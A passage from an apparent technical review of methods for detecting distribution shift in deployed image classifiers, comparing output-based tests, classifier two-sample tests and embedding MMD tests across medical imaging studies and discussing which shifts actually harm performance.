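Black-box shift detection uses the deployed classifier's predictions instead of embeddings. It runs the classifier on reference and new images and tests whether the outputs have the same distribution. In the "hard" version, Rabanser and colleagues count how often the classifier predicts each class and use a chi-squared test to compare the counts. In the "soft" version, they run a KS test on the predicted probability of each class, with a Bonferroni correction. The method takes almost no extra work because the operator already has the classifier.

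Suppose a pneumonia classifier flags every X-ray with a cloudy patch. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 4% = 4.1% of X-rays. When 5% have it, it flags 7.8%. The monitor can even work backwards to the true prevalence:

(0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of labels does. Only the prevalence of the classes can change, every class in the new data must also occur in the old, and the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of predictions against true labels, must be invertible. In this example, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates, so an inaccurate or biased classifier can still work.

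The first assumption is the most likely to fail. If the prevalence stays at 0.1% but a new scanner makes patches appear on 7.7% of healthy patients' X-rays, the classifier again flags 7.8% of all X-rays. The formula then gives a prevalence of 5%, which is 50 times the true value.

An acquisition shift can also leave the outputs unchanged. The classifier that used only the first number of the imaginary strong encoder's embedding gives the same answers at both JPEG qualities, so an output-based detector cannot detect the shift, but a test on the embeddings would detect it easily.

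### Training a classifier to tell new from old

Another approach is to let a classifier look for the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the reference images 0 and an equal number of new images 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
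4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, which is what any classifier would average if nothing had changed.

On unchanged data, the number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as coin tosses. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

The method trains a classifier to find differences in the embeddings, so the operator doesn't have to choose a coordinate or a kernel. But the images used for training can't also be used for testing. A more flexible classifier can find more complicated differences, though it needs a larger share of the data for training.

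Reducing each image to a right or wrong answer also wastes information. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one coordinate, the best possible classifier is right 54.0% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, it needs about 486 test images per group to detect the shift 80% of the time, plus any images used to train it. Comparing averages in a known direction takes 310 per group.

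Kübler and colleagues recover much of this loss by keeping the classifier's score for each image and testing the difference between the two groups' average scores. They prove that training with squared error leads to the score that gives the test the greatest power. The permutation test then takes little compute because it shuffles the finished scores without retraining the classifier.

The method's main drawback is that a new classifier must be trained for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider impractical for continuous monitoring. An advantage is that it shows which images differ most. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that should have been split at random. Many of the images the classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training images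 leaned slightly further to the right, which is hard to notice without being told to look. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why monitors shrink embeddings first

Most embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and a subtle shift may affect few of them. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two reference images then averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78. Moving one coordinate by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the average squared distance between a new image and a reference image. With only 32 coordinates, including the one that moved, the increase is still 0.04, but the standard deviation falls to 16.

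*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) proves that the power of these tests falls polynomially as the number of dimensions grows, provided that the comparison is fair and the difference to detect doesn't also grow.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is commonly used to reduce the number of dimensions before testing. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Roschewitz and colleagues keep 32 such components of a ResNet-50's embedding before calculating MMD. Using fewer dimensions also reduces computing time and, when each coordinate is tested separately, makes the Bonferroni correction smaller.

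But PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, and a new camera may change different ones. The imaginary faint encoder's second number carries only a slight trace of JPEG quality, so keeping one component would discard that trace. The method works best when a shift moves the embeddings along directions in which ordinary pictures differ.

### Judging a single image by the length of its embedding

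A monitor that has to check each image as it arrives can't average over hundreds of them. Instead, it usually calculates a score for each image and compares it with a threshold chosen from the scores of reference images. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) proposes a test that sets the threshold without reference images.

LeJEPA is a self-supervised method that, like SimCLR, matches the embeddings of altered views of the same picture. An additional term in the loss pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution, with equal spread in all directions. Das and Chaudhari replace that term with their own, PolarReg, which controls the lengths of the embeddings and the spread of their directions separately. For embeddings of 256 numbers, the lengths should then follow the χ₂₅₆ distribution, in which most lengths are close to 16 and 5% are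 below about 14.8.

Unusual images tend to have shorter embeddings. If the encoder places the views of a picture in different directions, the penalty for their disagreement grows with the square of their length, so training shortens them. Views of a clear, typical picture agree better and can stay long. The test therefore has three steps:

1. Calculate the length of the image's embedding.
2. Find the probability that a value from χ₂₅₆ is at most this length. For a length of 14.5, it is about 0.02.
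3. Flag the image if the probability is below the chosen level, such as 0.05.

Das and Chaudhari trained a vision transformer on ImageNet in this way and measured how well the test separated unusual images from ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, contrast reduced to a half | 0.50 |
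| ImageNet, contrast reduced to a tenth | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, averaged over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, averaged over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |

The test is useful for detecting images that don't belong in the stream, but not for detecting subtle changes. Das and Chaudhari suggest that the encoder ignores mild blur and contrast changes because its training included such alterations. The 256 numbers are also the output of a projection head, which in SimCLR discards more low-level information than the stage before it. The AUROC of 0.50 applies only to the embedding's length, so its direction may still reflect the blur.

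The AUROC also doesn't show whether the test works without calibration. It depends only on how the images rank, and would be the same if every embedding were twice as long as χ₂₅₆ predicts. To check that the 5% threshold is accurate without calibration, one would need to count how many ordinary photographs fall below it. CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings have no prescribed length distribution, so users of those encoders still need reference images to set a threshold.

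### Images that are not independent

All the tests on groups of images assume that the images are drawn independently from the distribution. Medical images often break this assumption. In EMBED, a mammogram dataset that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each exam has four images, two of each breast. If an embedding coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same exam, its average over 400 images from 100 exams is only as precise as an average over 160 independent images. A test that treats all 400 as independent underestimates the random variation, which raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 22%.

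Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams and kept only one exam per patient, because shuffling individual images puts images from the same exam into both groups, which never happens in the real comparison.

Cameras cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a hospital group has ten scanners, each with its own signature, and last night's 500 images all came from one of them, those images will probably differ from a reference set that mixes all ten, even though no scanner has changed. When testing for a shift across the whole group, the 500 images count as a sample of one scanner. Consecutive video frames are a more extreme case, because a thousand of them may be nearly identical. Testing every night also adds false alarms, which a monitor has to control separately.

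### A reference set with different content

A significant result shows that the two sets differ, but the cause may be their content. *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) reports extremely small p-values from MMD tests on the pixels of images from different cameras. The cameras were in different places, so the backgrounds and lighting could have produced the same result even if the cameras had been identical. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge a similar limitation in their aerial collections, which differ in geography as well as in how the images were taken.

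Roschewitz and colleagues correct for one difference in content, the prevalence of disease. They estimate the prevalence in the new images from the classifier's outputs, resample the reference set to match it and test the embeddings again. If the embeddings no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, they conclude that the images themselves have changed, and they use a further test on the outputs to check whether prevalence has changed too.

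Matching the reference set to the estimated prevalence is sensible, but the estimate can be wrong when the scanner affects the classifier. In the pneumonia example, the new scanner alone produced an estimated prevalence of 5%. Resampling the reference set to 5% would make the flag rates match, so the procedure could report a change in both scanner and prevalence when only the scanner had changed. Matching on disease also does not remove other differences, such as the patients' ages.

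### Looking everywhere at once

A test that watches every direction collects random variation from all of them. One simple test of this kind squares the difference between the two groups' averages in each coordinate and adds up the squares. Suppose again that one coordinate moves by 0.2 standard deviations, that there are 393 images per group and that the coordinates are independent:

| Coordinates in the sum | Chance of an alarm |
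|---|---|
| Only the one that moved | 80% |
| 32, including the one that moved | 24% |
| 768, including the one that moved | 7% |

The chance would be 5% even with no shift, so the test is almost useless in the last row. Under these conditions, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the camera and compression are unchanged.

The sum does much better when a shift is small in each coordinate but spread across many. If all 768 coordinates move by 0.05 standard deviations, the sum detects the shift almost every time, while testing each coordinate separately with a Bonferroni correction misses it more than half the time. The best test therefore depends on how the encoder responds to the change, which an operator rarely knows beforehand.

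An operator who anticipates a particular change, such as a new JPEG setting, can avoid this problem by testing for that change alone. The operator can recompress some spare images with the new setting, train a linear probe to recognise it, and then compare only the probe's average score on new and reference images. If the probe finds the right direction, the test's power is close to the 80% in the first row, but the test may miss a change that moves the embeddings in any other direction.

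## Which representations detect subtle shifts

A test on embeddings can only detect a change that alters the embeddings. This suggests choosing a representation that carries information about the property that may change, rather than one that training has made insensitive to it.

The rule is certain only when an encoder is exactly invariant, which is rare. If the encoder merely weakens a trace, a test over enough images may still detect it. A test can also miss a strong trace if it discards the coordinates that carry the trace, or if differences in image content obscure it.

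### Changes that cannot reach the outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a change for which the rule makes an exact prediction. They used two public classifiers for chest X-rays, each of which computes an embedding h of 1,024 numbers and then 18 outputs, z = Wh + b. If δ is a vector for which Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

so adding δ to every embedding leaves every output as it was. There is plenty of room for such vectors. Only 11 of the outputs are active, so vectors of this kind fill 1,013 of the embedding's 1,024 dimensions.

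Badea and colleagues added such vectors to each classifier's embeddings at three strengths and compared the altered embeddings with the originals. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the embeddings detected all six changes, while an MMD test on five of the outputs detected none. When they used vectors that also lay outside the 64 retained components, the embedding test missed all six changes too.

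They also tried the reverse, making the smallest change to the embeddings that would raise all five outputs by a set amount. With two other encoders, the output test detected all four of the larger changes, while the embedding test detected none of the six. This is probably because a shift can be large compared with the normal variation in five outputs but small compared with the variation in a whole embedding. With the original X-ray classifiers, though, the embedding test detected 83% of the changes and the output test 50%.

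The embedding test was better than the output test at detecting alterations to the images themselves, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. With 200 reference and 200 new images, it detected 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for the output test. At the mildest of three strengths, the rates were 90% and 45%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the embeddings lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

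### Noise in digits and small photographs

An early benchmark had favoured outputs. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise, rotated and moved the pictures, created adversarial examples and removed pictures of one class, changing 10%, 50% or all of the affected pictures. Averaged over all the shifts, the detection rates were:

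| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components of the pixels | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Predictions of a classifier trained to tell new from old | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The outputs had an advantage because many of the shifts changed which classes the classifier recognised or how confident it was. There were also only ten outputs to test, so the Bonferroni correction reduced statistical power much less than it did for the hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

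But the output test did worse on noise than the average suggests. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs, when false alarms alone would give about 5%. It detected medium noise in 37% of runs.

Kübler and colleagues repeated the benchmark with their own test, which trains a model to score how likely each image is to be new. They applied it once to raw pixels and once to the classifier's outputs:

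| Shift | Pixels, 100 images | Outputs, 100 images | Pixels, 10,000 images | Outputs, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 40% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| Medium noise | 43% | 0% | 83% | 13% |
| Strong noise | 67% | 57% | 100% | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 37% | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| One class partly or wholly removed | 50% | 77% | 97% | 97% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap on weak and medium noise is far too large to be due to chance. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the classifier's probabilities hardly respond to such noise. For shifts that do affect the outputs, using ten informative numbers instead of all the pixels reduces the amount of data needed, which matters most when there are only 100 images.

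The pixel test probably succeeded partly because MNIST digits have uniformly black backgrounds, where even faint noise stands out. The same noise would be hard to detect in a photograph of gravel. Neither benchmark tested the embeddings of a large pretrained encoder.

### Scanners and patients in medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues made that comparison with medical images. They simulated changes in how common each diagnosis or class was in all four of their collections, and also changed the mix of patients or equipment:

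| Collection | Classifier's task | Changes in patients or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia, chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Share of women |
| PadChest, chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Share of women; shares of two scanners |
| EMBED, mammograms | Breast density, in four classes | Shares of six scanners |
| RETINA, photographs of the retina | Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | Shares of three source collections |

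A change in the mix of scanners is harder to detect than the complete replacement of a scanner. Suppose the average images from two scanners differ by one standard deviation in some embedding coordinate. Raising one scanner's share from 40% to 60% moves the overall average by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and no single image looks out of place, because the reference set contains images from both scanners.

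Roschewitz and colleagues compared the classifier's outputs with embeddings from five kinds of ResNet-50:

- one with random weights
- one trained on ImageNet with labels
- the deployed classifier itself
- one trained on ImageNet by SimCLR, without labels
- one trained by SimCLR on the same type of medical image

For retinal images, the study also included RETFound, a vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder. For each setting, a reference set and a shifted set were drawn 200 times and the alarms were counted. The reference sets held 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. The shifted sets held 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams.

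With 250 exams, the output test detected a change in the mix of mammography scanners 25% of the time. Every embedding test except the one with random weights detected it at least 80% of the time. With 200 repetitions, these rates could vary by chance by about 6 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, no better than its false-alarm rate. The two SimCLR encoders detected these changes 85% of the time on average with 250 images, and always with 1,000. The two encoders trained with labels were less sensitive, and on RSNA neither detected a drop from 44% to 25% women, even with large samples.

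The SimCLR encoder trained on ordinary photographs sometimes detected shifts better than the one trained on medical images, especially with subtle shifts and small samples. A hospital can download such an encoder instead of training one.

Outputs were clearly better than embeddings for detecting prevalence shifts. Even with 1,000 images, the embedding tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. This fits the reverse experiment on chest X-rays, in which the other variation in an embedding could hide a small shift in the outputs.

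### Combining embeddings and outputs

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of test. Their detector calculates one p-value from the embeddings and one for each class from the outputs, then applies a Bonferroni correction. A two-class task has three p-values, so the smallest must be below 1.7% to detect a shift. The four-class mammography task has five, which lowers the limit to 1%.

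The correction makes each test less sensitive. An ordinary test of averages that detects a shift 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it 66% of the time at the 1.7% level and 59% of the time at the 1% level. In the experiments, this loss mattered less than the ability to detect more types of shift. With 1,000 images, the combined detector caught nearly every type more than 80% of the time, whereas each kind of test alone failed badly on some types.

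On unchanged data, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% for most collections and methods. The exception was EMBED, where the output test and the combined detector raised somewhat too many alarms. A possible cause is that each exam contributes four related images, which the standard KS test on the outputs treats as independent, whereas the MMD test shuffled whole exams. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to uneven class sizes, which can make small samples differ by chance, but this is less likely because a valid test already allows for chance differences.

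### Why retinal photographs seemed to favour other tests

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs to test three methods: a domain classifier, which learns to tell new images from old; an MMD test with a learned kernel; and KS tests on the outputs of a diabetic retinopathy classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that MMD is less accurate than the other two.

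The domain classifier performed best overall. MMD did badly on a shift towards lower-quality images, but it matched the other methods on a shift towards patients with additional eye diseases when it had 500 test images. It also detected every shift to only white, only African or only Asian patients. Both MMD and the output test missed a shift to only Latin American patients, whose images already made up 69% of the training set.

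The two studies used MMD in very different ways. Roschewitz and colleagues applied a fixed kernel to the embeddings of a pretrained ResNet-50. Koch and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each comparison, and because their kernel needed so much memory, they shrank the images from 512 to 96 pixels across. They also varied the domain classifier, which helps to separate the effects of the test, the network and the image size. These are the detection rates for the quality shift, after training on 1,000 images:

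| Test | Network | Image width | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | ResNet-50 | 512 | 81% | 100% |
| Domain classifier | ResNet-18 | 512 | 74% | 99% |
| Domain classifier | ResNet-50 | 96 | 45% | 98% |
| Domain classifier | Four convolutional layers | 512 | 6% | 18% |
| MMD | Similar small network | 96 | 15% | 42% |

With a small network, the domain classifier did worse than MMD despite using larger images. The weak MMD result is therefore probably due more to the network than to the test. Koch and colleagues conclude that image size was not a key reason for the gap. That conclusion is reasonable for 500 test images, but with 100, shrinking the images nearly halved the domain classifier's detection rate.

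They did not test MMD on the embeddings of a good frozen encoder, so their study is not evidence against that method. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test a domain classifier either, so we can't tell from these two studies whether MMD on such embeddings or a domain classifier is more sensitive.

Koch and colleagues also found that a change in patients can be hard to detect. When the new retinal photographs came only from women, no method had a detection rate above 18% after training on 1,000 images. The domain classifier reached 79%, but only after training on 30,000. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, whereas chest X-rays show anatomical differences between the sexes. The high detection rates for chest X-rays are therefore for visible differences, and only the scanner results are evidence about low-level traces.

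### Self-supervised encoders: weak traces, good detection

Self-supervised encoders were the best detectors of subtle shifts in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. They should have been poor detectors by the rule at the start, because Ramos and colleagues found that these encoders carry the weakest processing traces.

The two studies used different encoders. The self-supervised encoders in the first were DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3, while the second mainly used SimCLR, whose embeddings carry a good deal of information about visible alterations. Roschewitz and colleagues included no encoder trained on captions, and their supervised encoders were ResNet-50s, whereas the supervised encoders with strong traces were mostly ConvNeXts. In a separate study by Stojnić and colleagues, probes recovered JPEG settings from an ordinary ResNet-50 only 37% of the time, so SimCLR was not compared with a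 strong alternative.

The changes also differed in size. A new scanner can alter contrast, sharpness and framing all at once, whereas JPEG quality 75 is barely distinguishable from quality 95. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that linear classifiers using any of 11 frozen encoders could identify which of four scanners had produced an image of a blood cell. Cell types were balanced across scanners, so the classifiers could not rely on them. Accuracy was so high with every encoder that it hardly distinguished one from another. If all encoders carry a strong trace of the scanner, their sensitivity to faint compression traces may be a poor guide to which one detects a new scanner best.

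Pooling results across images could matter just as much. Ramos and colleagues scored probes on single images, but a shift detector uses hundreds. Suppose a probe distinguishes two equally common settings with only 55% accuracy. It labels 55% of images with the new setting and 45% of images with the old setting as "new". By the same calculation as for a shift in averages, about 390 images per group are enough to detect this difference 80% of the time. An encoder that looks almost insensitive in a probing study can therefore still be useful in a monitor.

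In two studies, faint shifts were hard to detect from single images. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detectors struggled with small covariate shifts when applied to a vision transformer's embeddings. Das and Chaudhari's length-based test had similar trouble with mild blur. Neither study measured how much pooling the same scores over many images would help.

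A linear probe can rely on a coordinate that varies very little, but the 32 principal components that Roschewitz and colleagues tested may leave it out. SimCLR's embeddings may contain more information about the scanner in those components.

None of these studies tests the explanations against one another. The encoders do differ, and the blood-cell results support the explanation based on the size of the change, but how much each factor contributes is unknown. A direct test would apply the same MMD procedure to CLIP, DINOv2, SimCLR and a ConvNeXt, once for a change of scanner and once for a change of JPEG quality.

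### Pathology encoders and the Fréchet distance

Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, compared more recent encoders on tissue images. Instead of MMD they used the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of embeddings by its average μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

FD = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + Tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_X Σ_Y)^½)

With a single coordinate, this distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The raw values depend heavily on the encoder. For two halves of the same collection, with 25,000 tiles each, they ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 across encoders. Bhat and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the same encoder's value for two such halves.

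| Encoder | Ratio, own collection against a public one | Ratio, change of stain on the same tiles |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 17.4 | 3.74 |
| Phikon-v2 | 16.6 | 3.72 |
| Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet | 16.3 | 3.34 |
| UNI2-h | 7.8 | 2.56 |
| Virchow2 | 7.6 | 2.56 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 7.3 | 2.32 |

The stain column is better evidence about low-level shifts because the two collections also differ in tissue and types of stain. Phikon-v2 reacts more strongly than Virchow2 in both columns. On the PathoROB benchmark, Virchow2's neighbours in embedding space depended much less on the hospital than Phikon-v2's. This insensitivity helps an encoder recognise disease across hospitals but may make it a weaker shift detector, so a hospital could reasonably use one encoder for diagnosis and another for monitoring.

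The ratios exaggerate the practical difference for a monitor that uses fewer images. The distance between two halves of one collection comes from sampling error and shrinks roughly as c/N, where N is the number of tiles per side and c depends on the encoder. If the true distance between two collections is D, the ratio is about

(D + c/N) / (c/N) = 1 + ND/c

so with 2,500 tiles instead of 25,000, CONCH's ratio of 17.4 would fall to about 2.6 and Virchow2's 7.6 to about 1.7. A ratio is also not a detection rate, and all six encoders registered the difference between the collections.

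The training method alone does not explain the grouping. UNI2-h, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath and Phikon-v2 were all trained with DINOv2's self-supervised method, yet Phikon-v2 is among the sensitive encoders.

Bhat and colleagues applied 25 alterations to 1,000 tiles and rescaled each encoder's distances to run from 0 to 1. All four DINOv2-type encoders responded much less to blur (0.03 to 0.13) than to JPEG compression at quality 30 (0.47 to 1.00). CONCH, which learned from captions, responded about equally to the two (0.22 and 0.24). DINOv2's standard training includes blur but not JPEG compression, so the lower blur scores are expected if the pathology versions kept that recipe. JPEG compression at quality 30 is visible, though, and milder compression might rank differently.

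### Earlier layers

A monitor can use features from an encoder's earlier layers as well as its final output. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that blur mainly disturbs the features of early layers, while elastic distortion, which bends shapes, mainly disturbs those of later ones. Because the type of corruption is usually unknown in advance, the paper's method averages scores from several layers. It is meant to detect images with unfamiliar content under such corruptions, not the corruptions themselves.

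In layer-by-layer probes of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, JPEG settings were easiest to recover after the third of five blocks. A test for a change in compression might therefore be more sensitive on that block's output than on the final embedding, although this advantage could disappear if the middle layers also vary more with image content.

### Choosing a representation

The best choice depends on which change the operator most wants to detect:

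| Expected change | What to compare | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer cases of a disease | The deployed model's outputs | Detection tests on three types of medical image |
| New scanner or mix of scanners | Embeddings from a frozen self-supervised encoder | Detection tests on the same types of image |
| Slight sensor noise | Pixels or simple pixel statistics | Detection tests on digits and small photographs |
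| New compression or sharpening | Embeddings from a vision-language encoder or a ConvNeXt | Linear probes on single images |
| Unknown | Embeddings and outputs together | Detection tests on medical images |

The evidence for compression and sharpening is the weakest, because a good probe result does not guarantee a sensitive two-sample test.

Monitors that learn what to track can detect a shift faster than monitors given its direction in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors for a stream of bird photographs in which either yellow bills or white crowns suddenly became more common. Some monitors tracked a fixed direction in CLIP's embedding space, such as the one from "a photo of a bird" to "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill". Others learned what to track as the images arrived. The fixed direction did fairly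 well for yellow bills, but all the adaptive monitors were much faster for white crowns. An ensemble of adaptive monitors was the fastest for both. These are changes in content, so the ranking may not hold for compression or noise.

The choice of statistical test also affects detection. Using the same ResNet-18 features of aerial photographs, Almansour and Tonguz found that the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, consistently detected a shift with only 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance rarely did with that many images. The rankings of the tests changed with the encoder and the image collection.

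A trial on the operator's own images is therefore a better guide than a ranking from another field. The operator can set aside some reference images, apply the expected change, such as recompression at quality 75, and draw 200 random samples of the size the monitor will use. If a test raises an alarm for 160 of these samples, its detection rate is about 80%, give or take 6 points. Running the same test on 200 unaltered samples gives the false-alarm rate.

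## Monitoring deployed models and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A software update on an imaging machine can disrupt a deployed model. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that the share of women a commercial breast-screening AI would recall for further tests roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography software. Recalibrating the AI's decision threshold lowered this recall rate from about 48% to 13%.

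A similar case could arise at a hospital that runs a pneumonia classifier on 200 chest X-rays a day. One night, the scanner's manufacturer installs software that sharpens the images more strongly. The patient population is the same as before, and the radiologists may not notice any difference.

### A monitor from reference set to investigation

A monitor for this hospital could work as follows:

1. The hospital stores a reference set of 2,000 X-rays, with diagnoses, from a period when radiologists had confirmed that the classifier worked well.
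2. A frozen self-supervised encoder computes an embedding of each X-ray, and the monitor also records the classifier's outputs.
3. The monitor collects the latest 500 X-rays, which is two and a half days' worth. This is the time window.
4. It compares the window with the reference set, using MMD on the embeddings and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs.
5. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value falls below the corrected limit.
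6. Staff look for the cause, check whether the classifier still works and decide whether to recalibrate it, retrain it or switch it off.

The window's length affects how quickly the monitor can detect a shift. One day after the update, 200 of the 500 X-rays have the new sharpening. If the update moves an embedding coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations, the window's average has moved by only 0.08. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day needs 25 days to fill the same window. A shorter window fills sooner but makes the test less sensitive.

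Pooling images from different scanners also dilutes the effect. If the hospital has five equally busy scanners and the manufacturer updates one, the overall average moves by only 0.04. Testing each scanner separately reveals the full 0.2 shift, but each window then takes five times as long to fill, and the hospital must run five tests instead of one.

### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

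Badea and colleagues distinguish three properties of a shift. It is detectable if a test can tell the new data from the reference data, task-relevant if it changes the deployed model's outputs, and harmful if it lowers the model's performance on a chosen measure. Stronger image sharpening could easily be detectable in the embeddings without changing any diagnosis.

To measure harm, they altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways (ten kinds of alteration, such as blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths) and compared the Brier scores of two public classifiers before and after. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the true label (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). If an alteration lowers the predicted probability for a sick patient from 0.8 to 0.6, the squared difference for that patient rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

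The embedding test detected far more of these alterations than the output test. Badea and colleagues then tested whether any measurement on unlabelled images could predict how much the Brier score would worsen. For each measurement, they fitted a linear formula to one classifier's results on nine kinds of alteration, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind with the other classifier.

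| Measurement on unlabelled images | Average error in the predicted change of Brier score |
|---|---|
| Change in average predicted probability | 0.0068 |
| Change in average raw output | 0.0104 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.0126 |
| None (always predicting the average harm) | 0.0148 |
| Change in average embedding | 0.0153 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.0164 |

The top three measurements predicted harm significantly better than a baseline that always predicted the average harm. The embedding measurements did no better than this baseline, although the embedding test had raised an alarm for almost every alteration. Keeping more principal components of the embeddings raised the alarm rate further but did not reliably improve the predictions.

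The shift measures ranked differently depending on how harm was measured. MMD on embeddings predicted loss of AUC with the lowest error, 43% below that of always predicting the average loss. The change in average probability had an error 63% above that baseline. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, and the average probability can rise a long way without changing their order. The change in average probability had an advantage in predicting Brier scores because both are calculated from the same probabilities.

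Some detectable shifts improved calibration. In 22 of the 60 combinations of alteration and classifier, the predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies better after the alteration, according to one common measure.

The study is limited because its alterations were artificial and both classifiers had AUCs (0.733 and 0.714) below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. They disclosed that they had kept these classifiers anyway, and repeated the experiment with two better ones. Measurements on the outputs again predicted Brier harm best, but this time measurements on the embeddings also beat the average.

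### A large harmless shift and a small harmful one

Badea and colleagues added vectors to X-ray embeddings without affecting a classifier's outputs, which is an extreme case of a harmless shift. At the highest strength, the vectors moved every embedding as far as a typical X-ray's embedding is from the average, but the Brier score changed by less than a billionth.

Their reverse experiment produced small harmful shifts by making the smallest possible change to the embeddings that raised all five outputs. With the two better classifiers, the larger changes worsened the Brier score, but only the output test detected them.

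The hospital's update could cause either a harmful or a harmless shift. Suppose the classifier flags X-rays above a score that 5% of healthy patients exceed, and that healthy patients' scores follow a normal curve. If the new sharpening raises every score by 0.6 standard deviations, about 15% of healthy patients exceed the threshold, and false alarms triple. This can happen even if the embeddings move along only one direction. If the update instead printed a new label in the corner of every X-ray, the embeddings might move much further without changing any scores.

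Monitoring the AUC, a common way to track performance, would miss the tripling of false alarms. When every score rises by the same amount, sick and healthy patients keep the same ranking, so the AUC does not change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a real example of this kind of failure in models that predicted acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks matched the true risks less and less.

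### What performance tracking missed during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a large natural shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020, including during the first wave of COVID-19. Their classifier predicted 14 findings. They compared its AUC over time with MMD tests on the embeddings of an autoencoder, on the classifier's outputs and on both together.

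The COVID-19 experiment sampled 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods, separated by 30 days, and moved both periods forward through the data. The AUC barely changed when the pandemic arrived. The combined test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay.

None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the classifier may have continued to detect them well. The stable AUC would then be accurate, and performance tracking would not have failed. But a hospital would still want to know that a new disease had arrived, because the classifier had no label for it.

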